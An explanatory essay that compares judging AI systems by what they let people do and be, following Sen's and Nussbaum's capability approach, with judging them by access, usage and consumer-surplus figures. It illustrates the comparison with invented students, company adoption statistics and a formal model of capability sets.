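# Whether AI systems should be judged by what they enable people to do and be, or by access and use

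## What it means to ask whether AI improves lives

The capability approach is a framework in philosophy and economics for judging how well people's lives go by what they are able to do and be. The economist Amartya Sen proposed it in *Equality of What?* (1979), and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it. Rival approaches measure the resources a person holds or how satisfied the person feels. This dispute now extends to AI systems. Companies, governments and funders mostly report how many people have access to a system and how much they use it, whereas a follower of Sen would want to know what those people have become able to do.

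Suppose Leila and Tomas enrol in the same night course for electricians. Both have the same free AI tutor on their phones, and by the end of term each has used it for forty hours. Leila can now trace a fault through a wiring diagram on her own. She passes the exam and has a job offer from a local contractor. Tomas, who studied after late shifts and in his second language, mostly had the tutor finish his exercises, and he fails the exam. He still liked the tutor and gave it five stars.

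The pair is invented, but people who test such tools know the pattern. The *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which the Washington think tank Center for Global Development drew up with thirty experts, warns that students can use tutoring apps heavily without learning much.

An evaluator could measure four things about Leila and Tomas. An access metric records whether each of them could use the tutor, given its price, its language and their devices and connections. A usage metric records how much they used it, in hours, messages or return visits. A survey records how satisfied they were. A skills test, combined with some facts about the local job market, would show what they are now able to do and be. Tomas does as well as Leila or better on the first three measures, so only the fourth could put Leila ahead.

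Even that count does not show whether the tutor improved anyone's life, because "improved" is a claim about causes, and Leila might have passed with a textbook. An evaluator has to compare people who had the tutor with similar people who did not, and decide what the second group uses instead. According to the playbook, the alternative to an AI product may be a human teacher, a simpler chatbot or a paper exercise rather than nothing at all. Evaluators therefore have to decide both what to count and how to tell whether the AI system caused a change in the count. Even a flawless experiment on hours of use would not measure whether anyone can wire a house.

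### The chain from resource to functioning

Sen explained his distinctions with the example of a bicycle in a lecture on poverty published as *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983). A bicycle is a commodity, and one of its characteristics is that it provides transport. Having one gives a person an ability to move about that he may have lacked before, and moving about may give him pleasure. Sen held that this ability comes closer to what "standard of living" means than either the bicycle or the pleasure does. Someone who cannot ride may own a bicycle without being any more mobile. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* adds the example of a person with no legs who happens to find the bicycle delightful, and so has the resource and the enjoyment but still lacks transport.

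In Sen's vocabulary, a *functioning* is something a person actually does or is, such as cycling to work, being literate, being healthy or running a business. A *capability* is a real opportunity to do or be something the person has reason to value. Travelling is a functioning, and being able to travel is the corresponding capability. The difference matters when people turn an opportunity down. A person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally undernourished, but the one who fasts could have eaten. If Leila declines the contractor's offer so that she can look after her father, she has the capability to work as an electrician but not the functioning. An evaluator who looked only at employment records would not distinguish her from Tomas.

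In that definition, a freedom is "real" only if a person has the means to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a citizen who has the legal right to vote but no way to reach the nearest polling station, 200 kilometres away. She has the formal freedom to vote but lacks the capability. An AI tutor that anyone in the country may download can leave people in much the same position.

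Opportunities also have to be assessed together, because taking one can rule out another. A person's *capability set* is all the combinations of functionings open to her, including those she does not choose. The same encyclopedia describes a poor single parent who could take a job with long hours or give her children the care they need, but not both. Listing the two opportunities separately makes her look better off than she is. Ingrid Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, also takes from the economist Kaushik Basu the point that an opportunity counts only if other people's choices leave it open. In her example, a teenager whose family can pay for only one child's higher education has the capability to get it only if no older sibling has already done so. If the contractor in Leila's town has one vacancy, a tutor that brought every student up to her standard would not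 give every student a job there.

How far a person can turn a resource into functionings depends on *conversion factors*, which are usually sorted into three kinds. For a bicycle, personal factors include physical condition and having learnt to ride, social factors include whether local custom lets women cycle, and environmental factors include decent roads. None of these need be permanent. Robeyns describes a person who cannot walk, first in a town with bad roads and inaccessible buses, and then in a town where everyone who needs a wheelchair has a right to one, the buses take wheelchairs and passers-by help as a matter of course. The person has the same impairment in both towns but can get around much more easily in the second.

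Robeyns describes a sequence that begins with resources, which come from unpaid household work as well as the market. Conversion factors determine what a given person can get out of those resources, and the result is the person's capability set. The person chooses from that set, though tiredness, habit and upbringing can influence the choice. The choice leads to functionings, and satisfaction comes last. Laws and social norms affect the conversion factors, but they can also shrink the capability set directly. For example, where gay people risk their jobs or safety by living openly, having as much money as their neighbours does not remove the danger. People's choices also affect the resources and opportunities they have later.

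Access metrics measure the resource at the start of this chain, while satisfaction surveys measure the end. Defenders of the capability approach treat being happy as one valuable functioning among others, but they don't use it as a stand-in for the rest.

Use is harder to place, and the bicycle example is slightly misleading here. Riding a bicycle moves the rider, so time spent riding is fair evidence of mobility. But Tomas could have spent forty hours with a tutor and learned a trade, or learned nothing. The hours show that he had access and used it, which puts him past the first link in the chain, but they don't show how far he got. For some purposes, the use may itself be the functioning. A person who talks to a chatbot for fun is already doing what she values, so minutes of use may be a reasonable measure.

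Another approach, *resourcism*, holds that people's advantage should be compared by the resources they hold. Its main source is the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed that a theory of justice should compare people by their *primary goods*, all-purpose means that any rational person would presumably want, whatever else she wanted. Sen quotes Rawls's list as "rights, liberties and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect." Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods, while Rawls thought each person was responsible for fitting her aims to a fair share. An access metric for an AI system is resourcist in spirit but far narrower than Rawls's list, since it measures only one resource and leaves out the income, rights and standing of the person who holds it.

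A disagreement within the capability approach affects what an evaluator of AI would record. Sen usually speaks of a capability as an opportunity people have *reason to value*. Robeyns thinks it is a mistake to build value into the definition, because some opportunities are bad, such as being able to commit violence and go unpunished. She wants evaluators to describe every opportunity first and judge its worth afterwards. An AI system that helps one person write a job application and another write a convincing fraudulent letter has expanded what both can do. Only the applicant has gained a capability in Sen's sense, whereas both have in Robeyns's, and the evaluator must then say openly which gain to welcome. The choice of definition makes little practical difference as long as someone examines the harmful uses, and Sen's has the advantage of reserving the word "capability" for things worth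 promoting.

AI researchers often use "capability" differently from Sen, to mean what a model can do. The white paper *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in “the Wild”* (2025) uses the word this way when it describes benchmarks that assess "specific model capabilities". Abrol, Chia and colleagues do the same in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* when they compare the capabilities of a helpline bot with those of a human operator. "Model performance" is a safer term for this, because a model can perform well without expanding anyone's capabilities in Sen's sense. Tomas's tutor, for example, may have solved every exercise correctly without expanding his. Sen's concept also covers more than skill, because a capability depends on outside conditions as well as a person's abilities. A trained electrician whom no firm will hire has the skill but lacks the opportunity to work.

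### Who needs a verdict, and for what

"Evaluation" means different things to different professions. The Center for Global Development observes that technologists use the word for tests of model performance and safety, while economists use it for evidence on literacy, crop yields or income. The think tank's playbook divides evaluation into four levels, each led by different professions. Engineers lead on whether the system performs as intended, product managers on whether the product engages and retains users, behavioural scientists on whether it changes how users think and behave, and economists and other social scientists on whether it improves outcomes such as verified learning, illness or earnings. These groups make different decisions, and a measure that suits one decision may be useless for another.

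A company choosing features has to decide quickly and often. Abrol and colleagues give the example of an AI farming coach that could be chatty or concise. The developer can show each version to a random share of users and see which of them come back. These figures are easy to collect because the product itself generates them. They can also point to a lack of benefit, since a tool that people abandon is unlikely to do them much good. Waiting for exam results or job offers before settling the length of a chatbot's replies would take too long. But retention may not be enough to judge a product once it has millions of users.

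Funders choose among projects and have to justify their spending. Retention is a weak justification, and the playbook calls credible evidence on outcomes essential to decisions about expanding a product. But Abrol and colleagues advise funders to match their demands to the product's stage and not to ask for an impact study of something that still gives unreliable answers. The timing was right in one case they describe. The Brazilian state of Espírito Santo piloted Letrus, an AI platform that gives students feedback on their essays, alongside a randomised trial. Students who had the platform wrote more essays and scored higher on national writing tests than students who did not, and the state then extended it to all its schools. The test scores were a better reason to pay for the expansion than the number of essays, which measured only usage.

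The evidence a regulator needs depends on its legal duty. If it must ensure that every district can get a service, access counts may be enough. If it must prevent harm, it needs to know what happens to people after they use the system, including small groups whose outcomes an average would hide. It also needs evidence that can withstand a company's challenge, so it may prefer a crude figure that everyone accepts to a subtler one that is easier to dispute.

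Citizens judging their own society ask the broadest question, which is whether its institutions treat people fairly, and no single product can settle that. Rawls designed his list of primary goods for judging a society's main institutions. It would be odd to expect the list to rank two tutoring apps, or a retention figure to show whether a country is just. Robeyns therefore insists that anyone applying the capability approach state the purpose and audience at the outset, since these determine which capabilities to select and how precise to be.

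### Justification and feasibility

People who argue about whether to use capability measures or the alternatives often conflate two questions. The question of justification is whether, for a given evaluator and purpose, measuring what people can do and be is more informative than measuring access, use, satisfaction or primary goods. The question of feasibility is whether anyone can measure capabilities for enough people, soon enough and at a reasonable price. Someone could accept that capabilities are what matter but doubt that a ministry could ever measure them, or think they are measurable but deny that a government has any business measuring them.

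In *Equality of What?*, Sen called the ranking of different bundles of basic capabilities a serious problem, comparable to the one Rawls faced in combining primary goods into a single index. He also granted that if people were very much alike, an index of primary goods might be quite a good way of judging advantage. Applied to AI, this concession makes part of the philosophical dispute empirical. If people convert a tool into opportunities at roughly the same rate, a simple count of who has it will rank them much as a detailed study of their lives would, and even a follower of Sen could use the count. The count becomes a worse substitute as those rates diverge.

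The Center for Global Development holds that no single measure of engagement or behaviour reliably predicts long-term outcomes, but suggests combining several into a "surrogate index", a statistical substitute for results that would take years to observe. Such an index would not distinguish Leila from Tomas if it counted only hours logged, but it might if it included a short test taken without the tutor halfway through the term.

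## The case for counting access and use

Tomas chose to spend forty hours with the tutor, then gave it five stars. A defender of usage metrics would ask what entitles an evaluator to overrule him. He failed the exam, but he may have cared less about it than about getting through his homework after a late shift, and the tutor did help with that. He knows better than the evaluator what he was trying to do and how else he could have spent his evenings.

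Counting use also has practical advantages. Companies record use as it happens, so nobody has to rely on users' memories or a researcher's guess about what they gained. These records are inexpensive to collect and current. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in late October, covers messages that people sent to ChatGPT in September. The records also allow comparison across countries. Microsoft's latest figures cover 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), whereas a test of wiring skills would need new questions for every language and building code.

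The case for counting use is stronger for general-purpose systems. An evaluator can set a maths test for users of a maths tutor, but a general-purpose chatbot has no single outcome to test. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses a classifier to sort messages into 53 categories. One person may ask about a rash, a tenancy agreement and a cake recipe on the same day. An evaluator who measured the result of each would still have to decide how much each should count relative to the others. Counting use leaves that judgement to the user, who decides after each answer whether it was good enough to come back.

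Access metrics have a similar defence. A government can offer everyone a connection and a cheap service without telling anyone what to do with them, and citizens can check whether it has made that offer. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* goes further and calls for treating access to AI "as a basic right", since people can use the technology to "unlock their potential and shape their own future." That reason is close to Sen's, because it values access for what people can do with it. Anyone who counts access for this reason is using it as a stand-in for capabilities, and has to show that it is a good one.

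### From choice to benefit

The main philosophical support for usage metrics comes from *revealed preference*, the idea that people's choices show what they prefer. The economist Paul Samuelson developed it in 1938 to explain what people buy without making claims about their inner states. To defend usage metrics, one also has to treat choice as evidence of benefit. For Leila, the argument runs as follows:

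1. On a given evening she could open the tutor, read the textbook, watch a free video or ring a classmate.
2. She opens the tutor, so she prefers it to the other three, given what each costs her in time and money.
3. She has done this for weeks and has seen how her exercises turned out, so her preference rests on experience.
4. She knows her own aims and circumstances better than an evaluator does, so her informed preference is the best available evidence of what is good for her. The tutor is therefore worth more to her than the alternatives.

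The argument needs four assumptions. One is that Leila can judge what she is getting. That is easy with a cover letter but harder with legal advice, where a mistake may surface years later. Tomas could see that the tutor had finished his exercises, but perhaps not how little he was learning.

Another condition is self-control, since what a person does in the moment has to match what she would choose on reflection. Someone who talks to a chatbot until three in the morning and regrets it every time does not meet this condition.

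She also needs real alternatives. If her college has closed its evening help desk and she can't afford the textbook, her forty hours with the tutor show only that it is better than nothing. People with poor options may also have lowered their expectations to match, which philosophers call adaptive preference.

Finally, the use must be voluntary. If Leila's teacher requires the tutor, her hours are evidence of the teacher's preference.

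Even when all four hold, we can conclude only that the user prefers the tutor to the alternatives, not by how much. If a tool is free, it has to be worth only the few minutes a person spends on it. Use also reveals only the user's preferences, so a fraudster's daily return to a chatbot shows that he prefers it but tells us nothing about what his victims would prefer.

### What companies count and what they infer

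OpenAI had more than 1 billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By December, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying subscribers, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

The most detailed public study of what these people do is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming. It classified a sample of conversations automatically and found that practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. Messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total. *How People Use ChatGPT* concludes that ChatGPT "provides economic value through decision support". The classification shows that people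 often ask for help with decisions, but it doesn't record how those decisions turned out, so the claim that the help has value rests on the revealed-preference argument. National Review reported from the same study that about 10% of messages ask for tutoring or teaching, which would include Leila's and Tomas's.

OpenAI reported in June 2026 that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. It presents its findings on adoption as a picture of "how AI is benefiting a large swath of humanity."

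Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide use generative AI, with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. For the second quarter, the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *微软报告* (2026), reports Microsoft's worldwide figure as 18.8%, with 28.8% in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and 16.2% in the Global South. Microsoft infers less about benefit than OpenAI does and uses the figures mainly to show a widening divide. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* defends the measure as the strongest available across countries but grants that "no single metric is perfect".

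Microsoft estimates these numbers by scaling up activity on its own platforms to each country's population. Where it has too little data, as in many countries of Sub-Saharan Africa, it assigns the regional average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The choice of method matters even in a country with plenty of data. A survey by the economist Alexander Bick and colleagues found that 56% of American adults used generative AI in late 2025, far above Microsoft's figure for early 2026.

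Two usage metrics can also show opposite trends. Microsoft reports that the gap between North and South is growing, while OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) says "the adoption gap is closing". This may be partly because OpenAI looks at countries' rank in messages per person and, in its June report, at relative growth, while Microsoft compares shares of the population. If use rises from 1% to 3% in a poor country and from 20% to 30% in a rich one, relative growth is much faster in the poor country, but the gap widens from 19 percentage points to 27. A funder who wants to know whether poorer countries are catching up must first choose between these measures.

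Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has moved furthest beyond plain counting. The January edition of its Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) introduced measures of how complex users' tasks are, how much autonomy they give Claude, whether Claude succeeds and whether they are using it for work, education or personal purposes. Claude produces these measures by answering questions about anonymised transcripts. A transcript can show that Claude explained a wiring diagram well, but not whether the user later passed an exam. In the June edition, Anthropic acknowledged that it had "lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside of user sessions", and reported the first results of a survey it had launched in April to ask people directly.

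### Putting a price on the benefit

A headcount treats someone who could not work without a chatbot the same as someone who would hardly miss it. Economists try to measure this difference with *consumer surplus*, which is the most a person would pay for something minus what she pays. If Leila would pay up to $50 a month for an AI tutor that costs $20, her surplus is $30. GDP counts only the $20, and would count nothing if the tutor were free.

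Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, proposed estimating surplus from the smallest payment people would accept to give up a service. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that this payment equals the surplus because people who give up a service also stop paying for it. If Leila pays $20 for tutoring that is worth $50 to her, any offer above $30 to give it up would leave her better off.

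Suppose five people use a free chatbot, and the least they would accept to give it up for a month is $1, $4, $10, $85 and $400. Their combined surplus is $500 a month, or $6,000 a year. The mean is $100 and the median is $10. Researchers can recover the mean without asking anyone to name a minimum. They offer each person in a large sample one random amount and work out what share of people refuse at each level. With users like these five, the calculation looks like this:

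| Size of offer | Share who refuse | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $1 | 100% | $1 × 1.0 = $1.00 |
| $1 to $4 | 80% | $3 × 0.8 = $2.40 |
| $4 to $10 | 60% | $6 × 0.6 = $3.60 |
| $10 to $85 | 40% | $75 × 0.4 = $30.00 |
| $85 to $400 | 20% | $315 × 0.2 = $63.00 |
| Total | | $100.00 |

In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a given sum between $1 and $500 (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). A curve fitted to the answers gave a mean value of $124.50 a month. Across 115 million users, that makes about $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. They cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue from such tools in 2025. Collis and Brynjolfsson had earlier put the consumer surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, in a Wall Street Journal article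 quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's newest estimate, for July 2026, is $183 billion. The rise since March came from additional users, as individual valuations had fallen slightly.

The medians are far lower. Half of users would have accepted about $11 to give up AI for a month in March 2026, and $3.39 in July 2025 (the paper also gives that figure as $2.27). In a smaller survey in December 2024, the median was 52 cents. Nearly half of American adults were using generative AI by then, so a headcount would have suggested that it mattered a great deal to many people, even though the typical user would have given up a month of it for very little money.

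A minority accounts for much of the total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12% of respondents refused even $500. If 12% of all users would also refuse, they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 mean, and would contribute more if the calculation did not stop at $500.

Defenders of usage metrics can point to the finding that how often people used AI predicted their valuation of it better than anything else. The median valuation was about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. Frequency of use is thus a fair sign of how much people think a tool is worth to them. But the offers were hypothetical and, as the paper acknowledges, people may answer such questions differently from how they would act. Consumer surplus estimated this way gives a sense of the scale of the benefit, but it lacks the best feature of usage metrics, which is that they record what people actually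 do.

### Where choice may mislead

Nearly half of the respondents in March used AI for work, and some may have had little say in it. A defender of counting access and use can reply that most use is voluntary. In OpenAI's published figures, which exclude accounts managed by organisations, most messages are unrelated to work. A firm that pays for a tool also has reason to check that it helps.

This answers the worry about bosses better than the worry about competitors. If every freelance translator in a city started using AI, and turnaround times halved and rates fell, each translator would want a large payment to give it up for a month, because she would lose her clients to the others. Yet all of them might prefer that nobody had it. The survey measures what a person would accept to give up AI, presumably while everyone else keeps it, so it would count the translators' fear of losing clients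 as a large benefit. Researchers could check for this by also asking what people would accept if their competitors gave it up too.

Habit is another problem for measures of use. When people send 50% more messages after six months, they may have discovered new uses or become hooked. OpenAI favours the first explanation, and the doubling in the kinds of task people try seems to support it, but that figure is a running total of everything a person has ever tried, so it can only go up. Consumer surplus can't distinguish the two explanations either, since a heavy smoker would also want a lot of money to stop for a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list "digital addiction" among the effects they leave out. A defender can fairly say that many habits are good and that anyone who suspects compulsion should produce evidence of it. One way would be to offer users a free way to cap their own time and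 see how many take it. Showing whether heavier users live better would require separate evidence about their lives.

Usage metrics also don't distinguish people who don't want AI from people who can't get it, just as a record of who has eaten doesn't distinguish people who are fasting from people who are starving. The natural solution is to count access as well. Someone who has a phone, a connection and a free AI service in her own language but doesn't use the service has probably chosen not to. Lack of means is also unlikely to be the main reason use is so much lower in the United States than in the United Arab Emirates. But access metrics often miss barriers inside the home. OpenAI found that people with typically masculine names dominate use in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali, among other countries. Women there may be less interested, or a husband or brother may keep the family's only phone.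 A survey of whether households have a phone would count women in both situations as having access.

The last difficulty is that a dollar usually matters less to a rich person, so rich people may ask for more to give up the same thing. Adding up dollars would then give their gains extra weight. This seems to be a minor problem within the United States, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only a weak link between income and valuation. If anything, when a poor and a rich user both ask for $50, the poor user is probably giving up more, and the total understates her gain. Collis has also argued in slides that digital goods in general reduce inequality in welfare across countries.

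Differences in income between countries are much larger, though. A student in Lagos who lives on $200 a month might give up her tutor for $15, while a consultant in Chicago who earns $8,000 might want $150. The consultant's answer adds ten times as much to the total, even though the student's is a larger share of her income (7.5%, compared with under 2%). Economists can correct for this by giving more weight to a poor person's dollar, but someone has to decide how much more, and that can't be worked out from users' choices.

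## The case for measuring what people are able to do and be

An economist who gave extra weight to a poor person's dollar would still be judging that person's life by what she would pay for things. Sen thought that neither the goods people hold nor the satisfaction they feel is enough to show how well off they are. In his 1979 lecture, he tested three theories of equality on the case of a man with a disability who gets less satisfaction than others from the same income.

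A utilitarian wants the largest possible total of satisfaction. If an extra dollar would please a disabled man less than it would please someone else, the utilitarian gives it to the other person, and the man ends up poorer as well as disabled. Someone who wants everybody to be equally satisfied would give him more. Rawls's theory gives priority to those with the fewest primary goods. It would give him neither more nor less because of his disability, since Rawls's list of primary goods doesn't include it.

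Sen then supposes that the man is as content as anyone, perhaps because he has a sunny temperament or has learnt to expect little. He has the same goods as his neighbours, and helping him get about would be expensive and add little to total satisfaction. None of the three theories now gives a reason to help him, yet he still can't get about. Sen concludes that the man's claim to help must rest on that fact. He uses "basic capabilities" to mean being able to do things such as move around, eat adequately and take part in the life of the community.

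### Why equal goods leave unequal lives

The part of the lecture that bears on counting goods, and so on access metrics, runs as follows:

1. Goods matter because of what people can do with them.
2. If people were much alike, the same goods would let them do much the same things, and an index of goods would be a good guide to how well off they are.
3. In fact people differ widely in health, lifespan, climate, location, working conditions, temperament and even body size.
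4. People with the same goods can therefore often do very different things.
5. An evaluator who looks only at goods will treat some people as equally well off when they are not.

The argument depends most on how much people differ. Rawls had warned that hard cases can "distract our moral perception". If only a few people had unusual needs, a society might count goods for everyone else and make separate arrangements for those few. Sen replied that the differences are widespread. *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (Nussbaum, 2003) gives ordinary examples. A pregnant woman needs more nutrients, and it usually takes more resources to teach women to read in a country that has traditionally discouraged them from studying.

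Sen also accused Rawls of "fetishism", by which he meant treating goods as advantage itself, when advantage is a relationship between a person and her goods. Utilitarians avoid this mistake because they look at the satisfaction goods produce in people, but Sen thought they should look at what a person can do rather than at her mental reaction. He presented his own view as a natural extension of Rawls's, since Rawls had explained the value of primary goods by what they enable people to do. Thomas Pogge and other philosophers have since complicated this comparison.

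The charge of fetishism applies to only some uses of access metrics. A company that reports a million new subscriptions as a million people helped is confusing access with a better life, but a regulator who counts connections to find out which villages lack one is not.

Starting from ends also has a practical advantage. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it avoids assuming in advance that one kind of means matters most. Suppose a ministry wants more people to qualify as electricians. If it begins by counting licences for an AI tutor, it has already assumed that students lack tutoring. Asking first who is able to qualify and who isn't may show that the exam fee or the last bus home is the bigger obstacle.

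### Why options count as well as outcomes

This argument does not support measuring only outcomes, such as who is healthy, who can read and who has a job, because people with the same outcome can have different options. Sen gives the example of a man who fasts and a man who starves. *Creating Capabilities* (Nussbaum, 2011) describes the two men as having the same functioning in nutrition but different capabilities. A relief worker who went only by their weight would deliver food to the fasting man even though his larder is full, and if she aimed to raise his weight whatever he wanted, she would have to make him eat it.

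Sen suggested that an evaluator could also build the choice into the description of the outcome. Fasting would then count as a different functioning from starving, because it means "choosing to starve when one does have other options." With this "refined functioning," an evaluator can still record what people do, as long as she also records what else they could have done.

Another reason to count options is that doing so respects people who disagree about how to live. The Amish believe it is wrong to take part in politics but, according to Nussbaum, support other citizens' right to vote. They can have that right without using it, whereas compulsory voting would force them to act against their beliefs. Options may also be valuable to people who never take them. Economists have often valued a set of options by the best use a person could make of it. On that view, Leila, who was always going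 to become an electrician, would lose nothing if every other career were closed to her. Nussbaum rejects this and holds that freedom has value in itself. That is plausible for careers but much less so for brands of washing liquid, so an evaluator still has to decide which options matter.

Neither Sen nor Nussbaum thinks choice should always take priority. Nussbaum accepts compulsory schooling because children need it to have capabilities as adults. The philosopher Richard Arneson goes further and thinks governments should promote healthy living itself, rather than just the opportunity for it.

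Counting options makes measurement harder. Nussbaum infers from high political participation in the Indian state of Gujarat that its citizens have the capability to participate, and she adds that it seems hard to establish this in any other way. But while voting shows that a person was able to vote, someone who doesn't vote may have been unable to or may not have wanted to.

Usage metrics also fail to distinguish people who choose not to use AI from people who can't. Suppose Ines, a retired notary, has a laptop and an AI subscription that her daughter pays for, but never uses the subscription because she enjoys writing her own letters. Farid, a farm worker, reads poorly, shares an old phone with his brother, and speaks a dialect that the free chatbots don't understand. Both score zero on every usage metric. An evaluator who follows Sen would distinguish them by asking whether each could use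 a chatbot if they wanted to.

She would also ask what Farid is unable to do as a result. Say he gets a letter threatening eviction. If a legal advice office in his village reads such letters for free, he can defend his home without a chatbot, and his zero usage may not matter much. If there is no such office, it may matter a great deal. If the housing office closed its counter and took applications only through a chatbot, Ines could still use one, but she could no longer refuse without giving up the chance to apply. A follower of Sen therefore has no general reason to want either person's usage to rise.

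### Nussbaum's ten thresholds

Sen never drew up a definitive list of the capabilities that matter. Nussbaum thinks a theory of justice needs one, because freedoms conflict and some are bad. A factory's freedom to pollute limits its neighbours' freedom to enjoy clean air. She also denies that willingness to pay can settle which freedoms are important. Some motorcyclists would pay a lot for the right to ride without a helmet, and many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, but she regards only the vote as a requirement of justice. If she is right, asking people how much money they would accept to give up an AI system could give a badly wrong estimate of its importance, even after correcting for differences in income.

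Her own list comes from asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires. It has ten headings:

| Central capability | What a person is able to do, in brief |
|---|---|
| Life | Live to a normal age |
| Bodily health | Enjoy good health, with enough food and a decent home |
| Bodily integrity | Travel freely, live safe from violence and make her own choices about sex and reproduction |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Think, create and express herself, with an adequate education behind her |
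| Emotions | Love, grieve and feel anger without a life ruled by fear |
| Practical reason | Form her own idea of a good life and plan for it |
| Affiliation | Live with other people as an equal and with self-respect |
| Other species | Live in contact with animals, plants and nature |
| Play | Laugh and enjoy her leisure |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, own property and look for work on equal terms |

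Nussbaum holds that a just society must bring every citizen above a threshold for each of the ten central capabilities. Each country sets the exact level, within limits, through its constitution, courts and legislature. For some capabilities, only an equal level is adequate. Giving women half as many votes as men would be an insult however much influence those votes carried, but housing can be unequal as long as everyone's is decent. Philosophers dispute whether a single list can serve every culture.

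Nussbaum also forbids trading one capability for another. Suppose a government launches a health chatbot that books appointments quickly but passes users' political remarks to the police. An evaluator scores each of a typical citizen's capabilities from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. The citizen's health capability rises from 5 to 9, while their freedom of thought and expression falls from 6 to 3. The total rises from 11 to 12, so an evaluator who added the scores would approve. For Nussbaum, the fall below the threshold is an injustice that no gain in health can make up for.

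Poor countries can't secure everything at once. Nussbaum accepts that they may have to set temporary priorities and that one option can be clearly better than another, but she denies that choosing the better one removes the wrong. Poor parents in India, for example, may keep a child out of school because the family needs the child's wages. Kerala addressed this conflict with flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than the lost wages, and Nussbaum credits the programme with nearly ending illiteracy in the state. If officials had treated the family's choice as an ordinary trade-off, they might not have looked for such a solution.

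Nussbaum also borrows a way of setting priorities from the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, who look for "fertile" functionings that tend to lead to others. A small loan gave Vasanti, a woman she describes, a way to earn a living without returning to a violent husband, and it also helped her take part in politics and make friends. A funder with money for only one AI project could use the same test. A reading tutor for adults who can't read would probably lead to more new abilities and opportunities for them than an app that improves their photographs.

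Nussbaum's thresholds are less useful for judging most commercial AI products. A writing assistant that saves well-paid lawyers an hour a day probably moves none of them across a threshold. The thresholds also can't rank two such assistants, because her theory covers only the minimum that justice requires, not inequalities above it. They are more useful to a government deciding whether an AI system in its clinics or courts is acceptable than to a company choosing between features.

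Nussbaum also divides capabilities into two kinds. *Internal capabilities* are a person's trained abilities and states, such as Vasanti's skill in sewing or her new confidence. *Combined capabilities* are those abilities together with the political, social and economic conditions in which she can use them. A government that educates people to discuss politics but then censors them has produced the internal capability without the combined one.

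Leila's ability to trace a fault is an internal capability, while her opportunity to work as an electrician is a combined capability. The two also affect each other. Nussbaum points out that people usually acquire an ability by exercising it and may lose it without the chance to use it. If Leila can't find work for five years, she may forget how to trace a fault.

### A formal model of two users

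The philosopher Alex John London and the computer scientist Hoda Heidari have turned these ideas into a mathematical model for AI. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, build on notation that Sen devised. They describe a person by the following quantities:

- *x* is the bundle of resources she uses, including any AI system, and she can choose it from a set *X* of bundles within her reach.
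- *c* stands for her personal characteristics, such as her eyesight or her knowledge of a language.
- *s* stands for the conditions of her society, such as its transport and social norms. London and Heidari added this term to Sen's.
- *f* is a pattern of use, meaning one way of turning resources into functionings, and *F* is the set of patterns open to her.
- *b* is the resulting list of functionings, so that *b = f(x; s, c)*.

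*Q* is the set of every *b* she can reach by choosing an *x* from *X* and an *f* from *F*, and it corresponds to her capability set. When she chooses, she can pick *x* and *f*, but *c* and *s* are fixed.

Take Leila and Tomas on the first night of term. Each has the same tutor and forty hours to spend with it. To keep things simple, let *b* record three functionings with a 1 for yes and a 0 for no: handing in the coursework, tracing a fault unaided and working as an electrician. Tomas is tired and has to study in his second language. If he tries every exercise himself, he will run out of time before he has handed in the coursework or learnt enough to trace a fault. The two students can then reach these results:

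| Pattern of use *f* | Leila's *b* | Tomas's *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Try every exercise, check it with the tutor, then accept a job | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Try every exercise, check it with the tutor, then turn the job down | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Have the tutor finish the exercises | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

Leila's *Q* contains three different results, and Tomas's contains only two. His choice was sensible because having the tutor finish his exercises was the better of his options, but it still left him without a trade.

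A third student, Oskar, is rested and fluent but has the tutor finish his exercises because he would rather watch football. He has the same hours and exam result as Tomas but the same *Q* as Leila. A detailed usage log might show each student's *f*, and the exam shows part of *b*, but neither shows *Q*. The college needs to know about *Q* because Oskar may only need a warning, whereas Tomas needs something about his situation to change.

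The model also helps to identify possible remedies. A tutor in Tomas's first language would change *x*, language lessons would change *c*, and a law entitling apprentices to time off for study would change *s*. London and Heidari say that choosing among such remedies is always an ethical question. If local firms refuse to hire foreigners, the tutor might get Tomas to (1, 1, 0) but never to (1, 1, 1), so he would have what Nussbaum calls an internal capability but not a combined one.

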